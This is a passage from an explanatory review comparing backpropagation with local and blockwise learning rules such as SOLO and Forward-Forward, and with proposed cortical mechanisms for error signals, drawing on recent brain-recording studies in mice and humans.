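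Yin and colleagues trained 24-layer models on 15 billion tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss in nats, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely words. Accuracy is the average percentage of correct answers on six tests given without examples.

| Weights | Perplexity, backpropagation | SOLO, 2 blocks | SOLO, 4 blocks | Accuracy, backpropagation | SOLO, 2 blocks | SOLO, 4 blocks |
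|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 | 29.05 | 31.19 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 | 22.29 | 23.59 | 45.9 | 45.4 | 45.0 |
| 2 billion | 20.93 | 21.57 | 22.21 | 46.1 | 45.8 | 45.3 |

The accuracy figures understate the gap. Even the backpropagation models scored close to chance on two of the six tests, WinoGrande and ARC-challenge, so those tests could not reveal a difference. Without them, the gap for the largest model with four blocks grows from about 0.9 points to about 1.6. Perplexity is the more sensitive measure, and the four-block gap in perplexity fell from 11.2% to 6.1% as the models grew.

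Sharing tables worked better than keeping them private. At 1.3 billion weights with two blocks, private tables gave a perplexity of 22.73 and an accuracy of 43.8%. Comparisons with other work are less clear because the data and training lengths differed. On held-out text during training, SOLO's four-block gap at 340 million weights was 8% to 9%, while Moon and colleagues' transformer readouts had a gap of about 8% at 400 million weights with private tables. Only the comparisons that Yin and colleagues made themselves isolate the effect of sharing.

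### Why a common readout helps

Residual connections carry each block's activity into the next, so later blocks receive the earlier blocks' code. With private tables, each block can represent the same token by a different pattern, and later blocks have to convert between the patterns. Yin and colleagues tested this on a 40-million-weight model whose readouts consisted only of the table. Rotating the shared table differently for each block, which preserves its content but changes the code, raised perplexity from 76.2 to 89.4. Giving all blocks the same random table instead of separate random ones lowered perplexity from 116.4 to 104.4, so a common code helps even when it has no learned content.

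Sharing also brought the blocks' gradients closer to those of backpropagation. The angle between the two was about 71 degrees with random tables, 59 with private ones and 46 with the shared one. In image classification, sharing gave no consistent gain. Image classifiers have far fewer classes than language models have tokens, and even a random readout lowered their performance only slightly.

A block's error signal under backpropagation is a product of three factors: the error at the final output, the final readout's weights and the Jacobian of the layers in between. SOLO matches the readout's weights, apart from a scaling factor and the one-step delay. The other two factors remain local, so the error signal can still point in the wrong direction. In the small network, the final readout has weights of 2 and −1. Applied directly to a1 and a2, it outputs 2·1 − 1·2 = 0, which is too low by 1,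 although the real output is too high by 2. The error signals are then −2 and 1 instead of 6 and 0, an angle of 153 degrees. The small network has no residual connections to give its layers a common code, and this readout has no extra layers to translate one layer's code into another's.

The copy gives the earlier blocks information about how the final block represents tokens, learned from past batches. This information isn't credit, because it is the same for every example and no block learns whether its output helped or hurt the blocks after it. Feedback alignment, by contrast, sends back the final error for the current example. Refreshing the copy only every 50 steps changed perplexity by at most 0.4%, which would be impossible if the copy carried credit for individual examples. Backward feature correction is therefore still missing, since it requires the early blocks to learn how much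 of the error the later blocks have already removed.

The copy does more than provide a good table, however. Yin and colleagues also trained models with frozen tables from finished runs. A table from a SOLO run worked better than one from a backpropagation run, although the backpropagation model was stronger. The readout works best when it has been trained together with isolated blocks.

### Why Forward-Forward falls further behind with depth

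Forward-Forward gives its blocks much less information than a next-token target does. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) compared Forward-Forward with backpropagation and with local classification, in which each layer predicts the target. On CIFAR-10, with residual networks of 18 to 56 layers, backpropagation reached 95% to 96% accuracy. Local classification and related methods were 5 to 8 points lower, and goodness-based variants of Forward-Forward reached only 31% to 42%.

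In language models, the gap with backpropagation grew with model size. For a two-layer model with 7 million weights, perplexity was 3.7 times as high with Forward-Forward as with backpropagation, and 1.2 times as high with local prediction. At 12 layers and 124 million weights, the ratios were 9.2 and 1.5. In the other two studies, larger models had smaller gaps when split into four blocks, but there the number of blocks stayed fixed as models grew, whereas here every added layer probably also added a boundary.

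Wu and colleagues attributed the decline partly to the layers all learning at once, so that each update to one layer changes the inputs of the next while that layer is still adjusting to the old ones. They proved that the layers' average loss falls quickly towards an error floor rather than its minimum. In small test networks of 2 to 16 layers, the loss fell quickly for about 1,000 steps, then more slowly from a level that depended on depth.

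The other cause they give is that activity patterns for different inputs become more alike in deeper layers. A Forward-Forward error signal depends on the layer's own activity, as the 1:2 ratio showed, so similar activities give similar signals even when the examples need different corrections. Backpropagation starts from the errors at the output, which stay different. Wu and colleagues measured how varied the error signals are by their effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions they cover. They subtract one from each layer's effective rank and add up the results. In their theory, this total grows with depth under backpropagation but stays below a fixed limit under Forward-Forward.

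One experiment tested the role of isolation by splitting a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks of different sizes. Each block was trained on a Forward-Forward objective, with gradients passing freely within the block.

| Blocks | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Average effective rank of error signals |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of one layer | 53.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 of two layers | 58.1 | 5.1 |
| 4 of three layers | 67.6 | 4.9 |
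| 3 of four layers | 72.2 | 5.1 |
| 2 of six layers | 76.2 | 7.6 |
| 1 of twelve layers | 78.7 | 8.0 |
| Backpropagation on the ordinary loss | 85.7 | 31.7 |

About 26 points of the lost accuracy came from the boundaries between blocks. The other seven came from the objective, since they remained even when gradients could pass through the whole network. In a smaller network, Wu and colleagues directly changed the updates to spread them more evenly across directions. This raised Forward-Forward's accuracy from 47.4% to 57.7%, still 21 points below backpropagation, so a lack of variety in the updates explains only part of the gap.

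The proofs are much narrower than the experiments. The error floor is an upper bound, so the true error could be lower, and Wu and colleagues left open whether the floor is a product of the analysis. The result also holds only while the weights stay near their starting values. The proof that activities become alike assumes that every layer's weights are drawn independently at random, which stops being true once training changes them. This proof doesn't depend on the learning rule, so a network about to train with backpropagation could start with the same problem. Backpropagation and blockwise training differ in whether they correct it.

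The result for backpropagation assumes that the Jacobian from a layer to the output is nearly the same for every input. Wu and colleagues tested this assumption in untrained residual networks with scaled-down blocks and found that it held better as depth increased. The shattered gradients that Balduzzi and colleagues found in plain ReLU networks directly violate it.

### Memory and waiting time against added computation

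Training each block on its own objective mainly saves memory. In a pipeline of eight processors, ordinary backpropagation makes the first one hold the activities of eight micro-batches while it waits for their error signals. A SOLO block finishes with each micro-batch before it takes the next. In a test with a 96-layer model, this cut the memory used for activities on the most heavily loaded processor from 17.4 to 2.5 gigabytes. Backpropagation can reduce this to 2.1 gigabytes by rerunning layers, but it then trains at about three quarters of its normal speed.

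The readouts add computation. SOLO needed 11% to 13% more per token with two blocks, and about 32% more with four blocks at two billion weights. Moon and colleagues' transformer readouts added 39% with four blocks at 400 million weights and 78% at 125 million, where each readout took more computation than the three layers it trained. Both studies compared their methods with backpropagation using the same number of tokens, not the same amount of computation, so the gaps would probably be wider if computation were equal.

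Whether training gets faster depends on how long the processors would otherwise wait. With p processors and M micro-batches, local training is faster if the readouts multiply the computation by less than:

1 + (p − 1)/M

For eight processors, this limit is 1.29 with 24 micro-batches and 1.10 with 72. In the 96-layer model, the readouts increased computation by about 9%. SOLO ran 1.18 times as fast as the standard pipeline with 24 micro-batches and no faster with 72. The saved memory also allows larger micro-batches, which processors handle more efficiently. With the best micro-batch size for each method, SOLO was 1.44 times as fast.

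That 96-layer model was used only to measure speed, on artificial tokens. The 24-layer models that came close to backpropagation in quality have fewer layers per block, so the readouts add proportionally more work, and at a fixed micro-batch size these models ran at 0.72 to 0.91 times the speed of the standard pipeline. Yin and colleagues have therefore not yet shown a speedup and near-backpropagation quality in the same model. On the same eight processors, ordinary backpropagation with a full copy of the model on each one was faster than either pipeline, but it needed 40 gigabytes of memory per processor, compared with 5 for SOLO.

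Engineers can also choose how many blocks gradients travel through. Grigore, Georgescu and Ionescu (2026), in *LocalProp*, fine-tuned a 12-block vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Training four blocks at a time reached 86.2% accuracy with 1.46 gigabytes of memory, compared with 87.3% and 3.48 gigabytes for full backpropagation. Training one block at a time reached 76.7%. On ImageNet, the same one-block method reached 37.1%, compared with 76.9% for full backpropagation, so results on small images can greatly underestimate how much accuracy is lost by training blocks separately.

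Local training's advantage is clearest when the links between processors are slow. It sends activities forward but no error signals back, which halves the traffic, and a late message never delays an update. When Yin and colleagues slowed the link between two processors to one gigabit per second, SOLO lost 1.2% of its speed, while the backpropagation pipeline lost 51%. They simulated the slow link inside a single machine, so the result still needs to be tested across separate machines.

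## Could a cortical neuron receive an error signal

Training each block on its own objective avoids sending errors back, but accuracy falls as the number of blocks grows. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, also processes its input through a series of areas, so its neurons would presumably learn better if they received information about how they affect later areas. Since Crick criticized backpropagation in 1989, many scientists have doubted that this is possible.

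*Dendritic Localized Learning* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2025) names three main objections to backpropagation in the brain: feedback weights must equal forward weights, learning relies on a global error signal, and learning needs a separate phase. Two other objections are that firing rates cannot be negative and that nobody gives the brain a loss function. An earlier section covered the first objection, known as weight transport. There are replies to each of the others, but those replies add assumptions.

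Most of the replies rely on the shape of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. A neuron receives input on branches called dendrites and sends out spikes from near its cell body, the soma. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) describes two sets of dendrites. Basal dendrites surround the soma and mainly receive input coming up from the senses. The apical dendrite extends towards the brain's surface and mainly receives feedback from higher areas. Strong input to the apical dendrite can set off a calcium spike, a voltage change that lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds and can make the soma fire a rapid burst of spikes.

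The cortex also has layers, numbered 1 to 6 from the surface down. These are sheets of cells within each area, so a layer in an artificial network corresponds to a whole cortical area.

### Errors can be negative, but firing rates cannot

In the small network, b1's error signal is 4 and b2's is −2. A neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes per second. It could signal a negative error by firing below its usual rate, but a cell that normally fires twice a second has almost no room to do so.

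Separate neurons could carry the positive and negative errors. If the input is 3 and the prediction is 1, the positive-error neuron fires at 2 and the negative-error neuron stays silent. If the values are swapped, the negative-error neuron fires instead. The two cells can replace one signed number only if they affect their targets in opposite directions and with matching strength. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) reviews a circuit of this kind by Wilmes and colleagues. The circuit also divides each error by the variance that the neurons have learned to expect, so a mismatch of 2 counts as 2 when the variance is 1 and as 0.5 when the variance is 4.

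The error can also stay inside the neuron as a voltage in the apical dendrite, and this voltage can rise above or fall below its resting level. It can guide changes to the neuron's own synapses, but the neuron must still pass the error on to earlier areas.

Payeur and colleagues proposed in 2021 that bursts could do this. In their model, a neuron fires events, each of which is either a single spike or a burst. Input to the soma sets the rate of events, and input to the apical dendrite sets the probability that an event is a burst. Without a teaching signal, a baseline fraction of events are bursts. Each incoming weight changes in proportion to:

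(bursts − baseline fraction · events) · trace of recent input

If bursts normally make up 20% of a neuron's events, 30 bursts in 100 events give a factor of +10 and strengthen the active synapses. A negative error produces fewer bursts than this baseline, so 10 bursts give −10 and weaken those synapses. The original model needs a separate period without teaching to measure each neuron's baseline. A later version needs no baseline because it uses long bursts for positive errors and short bursts for negative ones, but this scheme has little experimental support.

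### Feedback would disturb the activity it should correct

Backpropagation's error signals don't change the activities of the units they reach. In the cortex, feedback ends on the same neurons that process the input. If feedback simply excited a neuron, the neuron would send a different signal forward, and its synapses could not separate the feedback from the input. A computer avoids this problem by finishing the forward pass before sending errors back. Quanta Magazine's *Neuron Bursts Can Mimic Famous AI Learning Strategy* explains that neurons can't stop processing the outside world to wait for an error, because we would have lapses in vision and hearing.

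Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, kept feedback in a compartment that is electrically separate from the one receiving sensory input. This let neurons in different layers coordinate their weight changes, and the network categorised images better than a single-layer network. The error was still the difference between two phases, one driven by the input and one by feedback.

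In 2018 Sacramento and colleagues removed the need for separate phases by using interneurons, inhibitory neurons that act on nearby cells. The interneurons learn to predict the feedback that normally arrives from the next area and cancel it in the apical dendrite, so any feedback that remains is the error signal.

Suppose the small network has such interneurons, and its feedback weights equal its forward weights. Without a teacher, b1's apical dendrite receives 2·3 from the output and −2·3 from the interneurons, for a total of 0. A teaching signal then pulls the output a tenth of the way to its target, from 3 to 2.8. The interneurons still predict 3, so the dendrites receive:

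- b1: 2·2.8 − 2·3 = −0.4
- b2: −1·2.8 + 1·3 = 0.2

Both numbers are −0.1 times backpropagation's error signals of 4 and −2. If the dendrites shift the activities of b1 and b2 by these amounts, that leaves −0.6 in a1's dendrite and 0 in a2's, which are also −0.1 times backpropagation's error signals of 6 and 0. These figures are for the first pass down, before the changed activities affect the output again.

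The cancellation has to be very accurate. If the interneurons predict an output of 2.9 instead of 3, b1's dendrite receives 0.2 when there is no error, and −0.2 instead of −0.4 when there is one. A weaker pull on the output brings the result closer to the true gradient, but it also shrinks the error relative to such mistakes. Von Hünerbein and colleagues noted that populations could match each other even if single cells don't, but they still found such a tight match hard to reconcile with interneurons that combine inputs from different cells nonlinearly. The network also needs either an input that changes very slowly or time to settle after each change.

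Bursts let one neuron send activity and error along the same fibre, and the receiving synapses separate the two. Some synapses weaken briefly after each spike, so a burst has little more effect than a single spike. In Payeur and colleagues' model, these synapses carry activity forward to the somas of the next area. Other synapses strengthen with rapid repetition, so single spikes have almost no effect. These synapses carry the bursts back to the apical dendrites of the previous area.

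A 2022 extension added a second feedback connection that transmits only the baseline. If a neuron in the higher area fires 100 events, of which 30 are bursts, one connection delivers 30 and the other subtracts the baseline of 20, leaving an error of 10. The network therefore doesn't need a separate period to measure the baseline. Greedy, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*, developed the idea into a theory in which feedback pathways to particular cell types control this learning. They also predicted that interneurons limit the number of independent dimensions in the feedback.

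Only simplified versions of the burst models have learned hard tasks. With spiking neurons, Payeur and colleagues' model learned XOR, and the 2022 model learned a small regression task. For image classification, both models replaced spikes with smooth population averages and sent activity and bursts directly to their targets. Even with these simplifications, Payeur and colleagues' rule was less accurate than backpropagation.

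Dedicated error neurons form a second pathway, which keeps the signals from mixing. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* proposes a circuit in which pyramidal cells in layer 5 represent the input and those in layers 2 and 3 carry errors. Error neurons send their output to error neurons in other areas and to nearby representation neurons. Each error neuron multiplies the incoming error by a signal from local representation neurons that encodes the slope of their activation function, which is how backpropagation computes errors in its backward pass.

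This model doesn't need a one-to-one match between the two kinds of neuron. Its connections between areas follow a map of the macaque visual cortex, including connections that skip areas. In simulations, it trained networks with many areas, while models that compute errors in dendrites failed to scale beyond two areas. But its error neurons can have negative firing rates, and its neurons don't follow Dale's principle, so it still needs something like the paired cells described earlier. It also assumes that the soma simply adds errors to its other input, although experiments show that feedback to layer 5 cells can amplify their firing nonlinearly.

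### A synapse has access only to local signals

The synapse from a2 to b1 can respond to a2's spikes and to conditions inside b1, but it has no direct access to the loss or the weights of later connections. The gradient for the synapse's weight is a2's activity times b1's slope times b1's error signal, so the synapse would have all the information it needs for the gradient if the error signal reached b1.

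In 2014 Urbanczik and Senn proposed a rule that obtains the error from two parts of the neuron:

change in weight ∝ (firing rate of the soma − rate predicted by the dendrite) · input

In the example, b1's forward input predicts an activity of 2, and feedback lowers the soma's activity to 1.6. The input from a2 is 2, so the weight changes in proportion to (1.6 − 2)·2 = −0.8, which is −0.1 times the true gradient of 8. The rule has to allow for charge that leaks from the soma. If the soma normally reaches only 90% of the dendrite's voltage, the synapse must compare the soma's voltage with that 90%, or the leak would produce a false error signal.

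The soma's spikes also travel back into the dendrites, so information about the soma can reach the synapse. But in 2023 Aceituno and colleagues objected that it is unclear how a neuron would subtract one compartment's activity from another's and deliver the result to the right synapse. Subtraction is also harder with spikes than with smooth rates, because a small difference in timing can turn an error of zero into a large one. Aceituno and colleagues' alternative uses the change in the neuron's activity over time, but it learns slowly, and nobody has shown that it can train large spiking networks.

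An error signal could reach a neuron directly, without passing through every area in between. In deep feedback control, which Meulemans and colleagues introduced in 2021, a controller measures the output error and sends a correcting signal directly to all areas. This resembles direct feedback alignment, but the controller keeps adjusting the signal to reduce the output error, and each neuron learns from how much correction it received. Direct connections to many lower areas fit the broad feedback found in the cortex better than strictly mirrored pathways do.

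### Nobody gives the brain a loss

A labelled photograph comes with a target, but nobody labels most of what we see. The usual reply is that the next input can serve as the target, because a network can predict it and compare the prediction with what arrives.

O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, built the temporal derivative model on this idea. The outcome follows the prediction within about 200 milliseconds, and each neuron's error is the change in its activity between the two, so no neuron has to represent the error separately.

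In O'Reilly's account, the switch between the two happens in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with many areas of the cortex:

- Many fairly weak connections from layer 6 of higher areas produce a prediction in the pulvinar.
- A few very strong connections from layer 5 of a lower area then impose the actual outcome. These cells fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise silent.
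- The pulvinar sends both states back to the cortex, one after the other, without subtracting them.
- Connections in both directions between cortical areas spread the change, so each hidden neuron's activity rises or falls according to its effect on the prediction.

In the small network, b1's activity would fall from 2 during the prediction to 1.6 during the outcome. This change over time carries the same error signal, −0.4, that Sacramento and colleagues' circuit would hold in the dendrite.

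The synapse still has to detect the change. O'Reilly proposed that it compares a fast and a slow average of the same calcium-driven signal. Suppose both averages are at 25 spikes per second when the rate rises to 50 for 100 milliseconds. A fast average with a time constant of 50 milliseconds reaches about 47, and a slow one with a time constant of 100 milliseconds reaches about 41. The difference of 6 strengthens the synapse. A fall from 50 to 25 gives −6, and a steady rate gives 0. Two competing enzymes could form these averages if CaMKII, which strengthens the synapse, responds faster overall than DAPK1, which weakens it.

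When a neuron starts responding to a new image, its fast average also rises above its slow one, even though there is no error. The mechanism therefore has to ignore changes at the start of the cycle and respond to those between prediction and outcome.

The features that help a network predict may also not be the ones an animal needs, a doubt that the jigsaw-trained ResNet-50 in the first section raised. O'Reilly suggested that slow predictive learning shapes the internal layers while a faster process tunes the output neurons for the current task. In this faster process, long-lasting voltage changes in the distal dendrites leave a trace for several seconds, so a later outcome can still affect the synapse.

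### Training under several constraints at once

A model can overcome one objection while remaining open to another, so Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) imposed four constraints together in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*. The work appeared in Cell Reports in 2026.

- Excitatory and inhibitory neurons are separate cell types.
- A synapse can't change sign.
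- Neurons send and receive signals in both directions all the time.
- Forward and feedback connections have separate weights.

Their main network learned MNIST digits. Each of its two hidden layers had 500 excitatory neurons, 50 inhibitory neurons that acted on somas and 50 that acted on dendrites. The dendrite-targeting cells cancelled expected feedback, as in Sacramento and colleagues' circuit. The network was trained on up to 50,000 images, one at a time and only once each.

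Two networks learned small tasks. The first classified digits accurately. The second sorted points into four intertwined spirals about as accurately as a network trained with backpropagation.

In one control, Galloni and colleagues froze the connections into the dendrite-targeting neurons at random values. Cancellation failed, weight updates aligned poorly with the gradient and accuracy dropped. Freezing the soma-targeting inhibition did little harm. A simple rule was enough to train the inputs to the dendrite-targeting neurons. It strengthens connections between neurons that are active together and keeps the total strength fixed for each neuron. The model therefore predicts that the dendrite-targeting neurons change their tuning as an animal learns.

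They also compared four rules for the forward connections. Three of them, which used the dendritic error or the change in activity it caused, gave similar accuracy. The fourth strengthened connections when a neuron's activity was above its recent average and weakened them otherwise. Its updates were nearly at right angles to the gradient, and accuracy was lower. One of the successful rules was modelled on behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, a form of learning that calcium spikes trigger in the hippocampus. This rule sometimes changed weights in the opposite direction to backpropagation but still learned well.

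Two of the original objections remain in part. Nobody knows how this kind of plasticity behaves when a dendrite's voltage falls below rest, so Galloni and colleagues used a simple linear rule for negative errors. Their neurons process the image continuously, but training still has two stages. The network settles on the image for 15 time steps, then a teaching signal based on the correct label acts for another 15.

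Random fixed feedback also worked less well than in Lillicrap and colleagues' experiments. Forward and feedback weights started only 45 degrees apart because all connections between layers were excitatory, but the angle between them grew during training. A rule that updated the feedback weights from changes in activity improved the match.

### The claim that only one theory is sufficient

O'Reilly argued that a theory of cortical learning must approximate an algorithm powerful enough for human-level intelligence, use known brain circuits, and explain the chemistry at the synapse. He concluded that only the temporal derivative model meets all three requirements, and called this conclusion "deliberately provocative".

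The first requirement favours backpropagation, as O'Reilly intended. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, found that the largest networks still rely on backpropagation or closely related methods. But the dendritic, burst and error-neuron models also approximate backpropagation, so this requirement doesn't favour O'Reilly's model over them. The evidence of scale also comes from networks trained with backpropagation itself. O'Reilly's spiking simulations have learned a range of cognitive tasks, which is much weaker evidence that the model can scale.

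O'Reilly objected that rival theories need separate populations of neurons for activity and error, which he considered unlikely in such an interconnected cortex. He also noted that standard predictive coding sends only errors forward, although higher areas clearly represent the input. The second objection doesn't apply to the error-neuron model, which sends representations forward and errors back. Neither applies to the burst model or Sacramento and colleagues' circuit, in which the same pyramidal cells carry activity and error.

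The temporal derivative model is most specific about the third requirement, but its chemistry is still a hypothesis. In a laboratory test, Jang, O'Reilly and colleagues found the predicted pattern of strengthening, weakening and no change. One of Galloni and colleagues' successful rules makes the same prediction, because it compares the product of two neurons' activities before and after the teaching signal. The test therefore supports a kind of synaptic rule but doesn't show that the pulvinar supplies the teaching signal.

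von Hünerbein and colleagues made a competing claim, that dendritic compartments are necessary for powerful learning that is fully local and has no phases. They discussed separating signals in time as an alternative but wrote that nobody had yet shown how it could support deep credit assignment in the way dendritic models do. The ten-layer ImageNet network that Kerjan and colleagues trained with equilibrium propagation is a partial answer, since it compares two settled states. However, its images stayed still for as long as it needed. If each cortical area took 10 milliseconds to respond, a signal would need about 100 milliseconds to cross ten areas, which is the whole outcome period in O'Reilly's model.

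The review shares four authors with the error-neuron paper, so its comparison is not neutral, but it sets out what each circuit predicts. The table adds the temporal derivative model.

| Model | Where the error is | What recordings should find |
|---|---|---|
| Dendritic cancellation | voltage in the apical dendrite | interneurons closely match pyramidal cells when there is no error |
| Error neurons | firing of cells in layers 2 and 3 | these cells fall silent after learning, while layer 5 cells follow the input |
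| Bursts | share of events that are bursts | this share follows the error, while the event rate follows the input |
| Temporal derivative | change in firing over about 200 milliseconds | synapses strengthen when activity rises from prediction to outcome and weaken when it falls |

Recording only the soma can't show whether a neuron receives an error signal, because in most of these models the soma's activity mixes the prediction with the error. Researchers need to record dendrites and somas together while an animal learns, and few existing datasets do this.

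## What recordings from brains show

Recording a neuron's dendrite and soma together can show that the two differ, but not whether the difference is an error signal. To tell, researchers need to know what the correct error signal would be. In the small network, we know that b1 should become less active and b2 more active because we know every weight between them and the output, but nobody knows how a particular neuron in the cortex affects behaviour. Valerio Francioni, who studied the problem at MIT, said that recordings of someone learning the piano would reveal brain changes that accompany better playing, but not which neurons to manipulate to make the person play better (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2026).

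### A task wired to a few neurons

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided the problem by creating the link between neurons and reward artificially. Nature published the work in February 2026. In the 2025 preprint, six mice watched a striped pattern on a screen. The pattern's angle depended on the activity of 8 or 10 pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain. The researchers randomly divided these neurons into two equal groups, P+ and P−. Activity in P+ neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in P− neurons turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received a drop of sugar water.

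The correct error signals follow from this design. With five neurons in each group, the output is:

y = (average activity of P+) − (average activity of P−)

Increasing a P+ neuron's activity by one unit raises y by 0.2, and increasing a P− neuron's activity by one unit lowers y by 0.2. If the loss is ½(y − t)², where t is the target, their error signals are 0.2·(y − t) and −0.2·(y − t), ignoring any effects the neurons have on one another. When y is below the target, every P+ neuron should therefore become more active and every P− neuron less active. A single number broadcast to all the neurons would not distinguish between the two groups.

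The researchers set the target so that the neurons' ordinary activity would reach it in about half of the trials. The mice succeeded in 63% of trials on days 1 to 8 and 80% on days 9 to 14. They improved mainly by reducing the activity of P− neurons, while P+ neurons stayed about as active as before.

Success at such a task doesn't by itself show that neurons receive separate signals. If ten neurons have error signals of equal size, the rest have none, and all neurons fluctuate independently, the variance formula for node perturbation implies that about 11 trials give a usable estimate of the gradient, however large the rest of the brain is. For one neuron, two trials are enough. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, mice controlled the speed of a reward port with a single neuron in motor cortex and improved within 40 trials, or about seven minutes.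 A broadcast reward could explain learning that fast, so the evidence for separate signals has to come from the dendrites.

### Opposite signals in the dendrites

Francioni and colleagues used a fluorescent protein that brightens when calcium enters an active neuron. They imaged two points on the trunk of each apical dendrite, one near the soma, as a stand-in for it, and one just below where the dendrite branches. Most bursts of activity appeared at both points, but their relative sizes varied. The researchers fitted a straight line to predict the size of the dendritic event from that of the somatic event, then subtracted the prediction from the measured size to get the residual. The residuals have no linear relation to the size of the somatic event, so any information in them adds to what that size provides.

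The next analysis compared two-second periods in which the pattern turned towards the target, so that the error fell, with periods in which it turned away. The table gives the average residual in standard deviations.

| Direction of the pattern | P+ neurons | P− neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the target | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Away from the target | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The two groups had opposite patterns in all six mice. P+ neurons are, as a group, more active relative to P− neurons when activity turns towards the target, so dendrites that just followed their somas could have produced the same result. But the opposite patterns remained among neurons whose somas were equally active in both kinds of period. The differences are small, about 0.15 standard deviations, but they rule out the idea that every dendrite in this area receives the same error signal.

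The recordings do not show that each neuron has its own signal, because the experiment distinguished only two groups, the P+ and P− neurons. Other neurons had no direct effect on the screen, but those whose activity was correlated with one of the groups had dendritic signals like that group's. Under backpropagation, these neurons would have error signals of zero unless they influenced the P+ or P− neurons. Perhaps they did, or perhaps the signal reaches whole sets of neurons that tend to be active together.

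The residuals also contained information about a trial's outcome. A classifier given the residuals of all the recorded neurons could tell successful trials from failures, though not very accurately. The table compares it with the same classifier trained on shuffled labels.

| Period | Normal | Shuffled labels | With dendrites inhibited | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds after the outcome | 63% | 52% | 48% | 51% |
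| Two seconds before the outcome | 57% | 49% | 54% | 50% |

In a second group of mice, Francioni and colleagues inhibited apical dendrites throughout the task by using light to activate a type of interneuron in layer 1. The difference between P+ and P− dendrites disappeared, and the mice did not learn. They succeeded in 51% of trials in the early period and 56% in the later one, neither reliably above chance.

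This is the only evidence in the study that the dendritic signals cause learning, and it is harder to interpret than the recordings. The light also made the somas active almost five times less often. The researchers recalibrated the target with the light on, so the mice could still succeed by chance, but neurons this quiet may change their synapses less, whatever signal they receive. In the inhibited mice, residuals predicted success before the outcome 54% of the time, with a standard error of three points. That is too close to the normal 57% to show that the information was gone.

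### Changes in error, not error

The recorded signals followed the change in the error, whereas backpropagation's signal depends on the error itself. Suppose the target is 1 and y rises from 0.2 to 0.4, then falls back. Backpropagation's error signal for a P+ neuron is 0.2·(0.4 − 1) = −0.12 when y is 0.4 and −0.16 when y is 0.2. Both values would increase the neuron's activity, because y is always below the target. The recorded signals instead reversed when the pattern changed direction.

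Such a signal could still be useful. If each synapse multiplied the signal by its own input, a P+ neuron would strengthen the synapses that were active while the error was falling and weaken those that were active while it was rising. A P− neuron would do the reverse. But Francioni and colleagues left open whether the signals change synapses or only affect what the neurons are computing at the time.

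The researchers also did not identify the source of the signals, which might be higher areas of the cortex, chemicals such as dopamine or local circuits. In about a fifth of the 466 neurons they examined, the activity of surrounding cells in the previous two seconds helped predict whether a dendritic event would be larger or smaller than expected. This is consistent with either local or long-range network input. It is also unknown whether each area computes its own errors or receives them from the next area, as in backpropagation.

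The result therefore does not rule out most of the models in the previous section. Dendritic cancellation and bursts can both deliver opposite signals to neighbouring neurons. The study did not record errors in layers 2 and 3, where the error-neuron model places them. Its two-second periods are ten times as long as the cycle in O'Reilly's temporal derivative model. Francioni and colleagues noted that difference target propagation could also explain the data.

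### Gradients and human brain responses

Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for errors passing through many areas of the human brain in a particular order, whereas the mouse experiment tested a few neurons in one area. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, they reasoned that if the brain sends gradients back through a network of neurons, the gradients should appear in its activity. Responses that match the forward activity of an artificial network should come first, moving from early visual areas to higher ones. Responses that match the gradients should follow, moving from higher areas back to early ones.

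Raugel and colleagues used two existing sets of brain recordings. In the first, eight people each viewed 10,000 scenes during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where blood flow changes in the brain. In the second, four people viewed 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head and gives much better timing than fMRI. They put the same images through DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels, and computed its activity and gradients at 12 layers. They then fitted a linear map from each layer to the brain responses and scored it by the correlation between predicted and actual responses to images left out of the fit.

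As expected, early visual areas best matched the forward activity of early layers, and higher areas best matched that of later layers. The correlation between an area's distance from the primary visual cortex and the depth of its best-matching layer was 0.35. In the MEG data, early layers reached their best match before deeper ones, also as expected.

The gradients also predicted brain responses, but in the wrong places and order. Gradients from deep layers matched early visual areas best, so the correlation with distance was −0.27. Gradients from all layers best matched the MEG responses at the same moment as the last forward layer did. A backward sweep would start after that moment and reach the earlier layers in turn.

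The spatial reversal is weak. Its correlation of −0.27 (p = 0.04) accounts for about 7% of the variation between areas. The lack of any order in the timing is harder to dismiss, because the same recordings did show an order for the forward activity.

Raugel and colleagues also checked whether gradients explain anything in the brain recordings that forward activity doesn't. They compared a fit that used 300 features of the forward activity with one that used 150 features each of activity and gradient. The combined fit did better, most of all in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. This held on average across eight vision models. When they trained DINOv3 from scratch, the advantage peaked after 10,000 training steps and then shrank, as the model's errors did.

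The extra prediction from a network's gradients isn't strong evidence that the brain computes gradients. The network calculates its gradients from its activity, so the gradients may supply combinations of image features that a linear fit to the activity cannot produce. A brain that doesn't compute gradients could respond to the same combinations.

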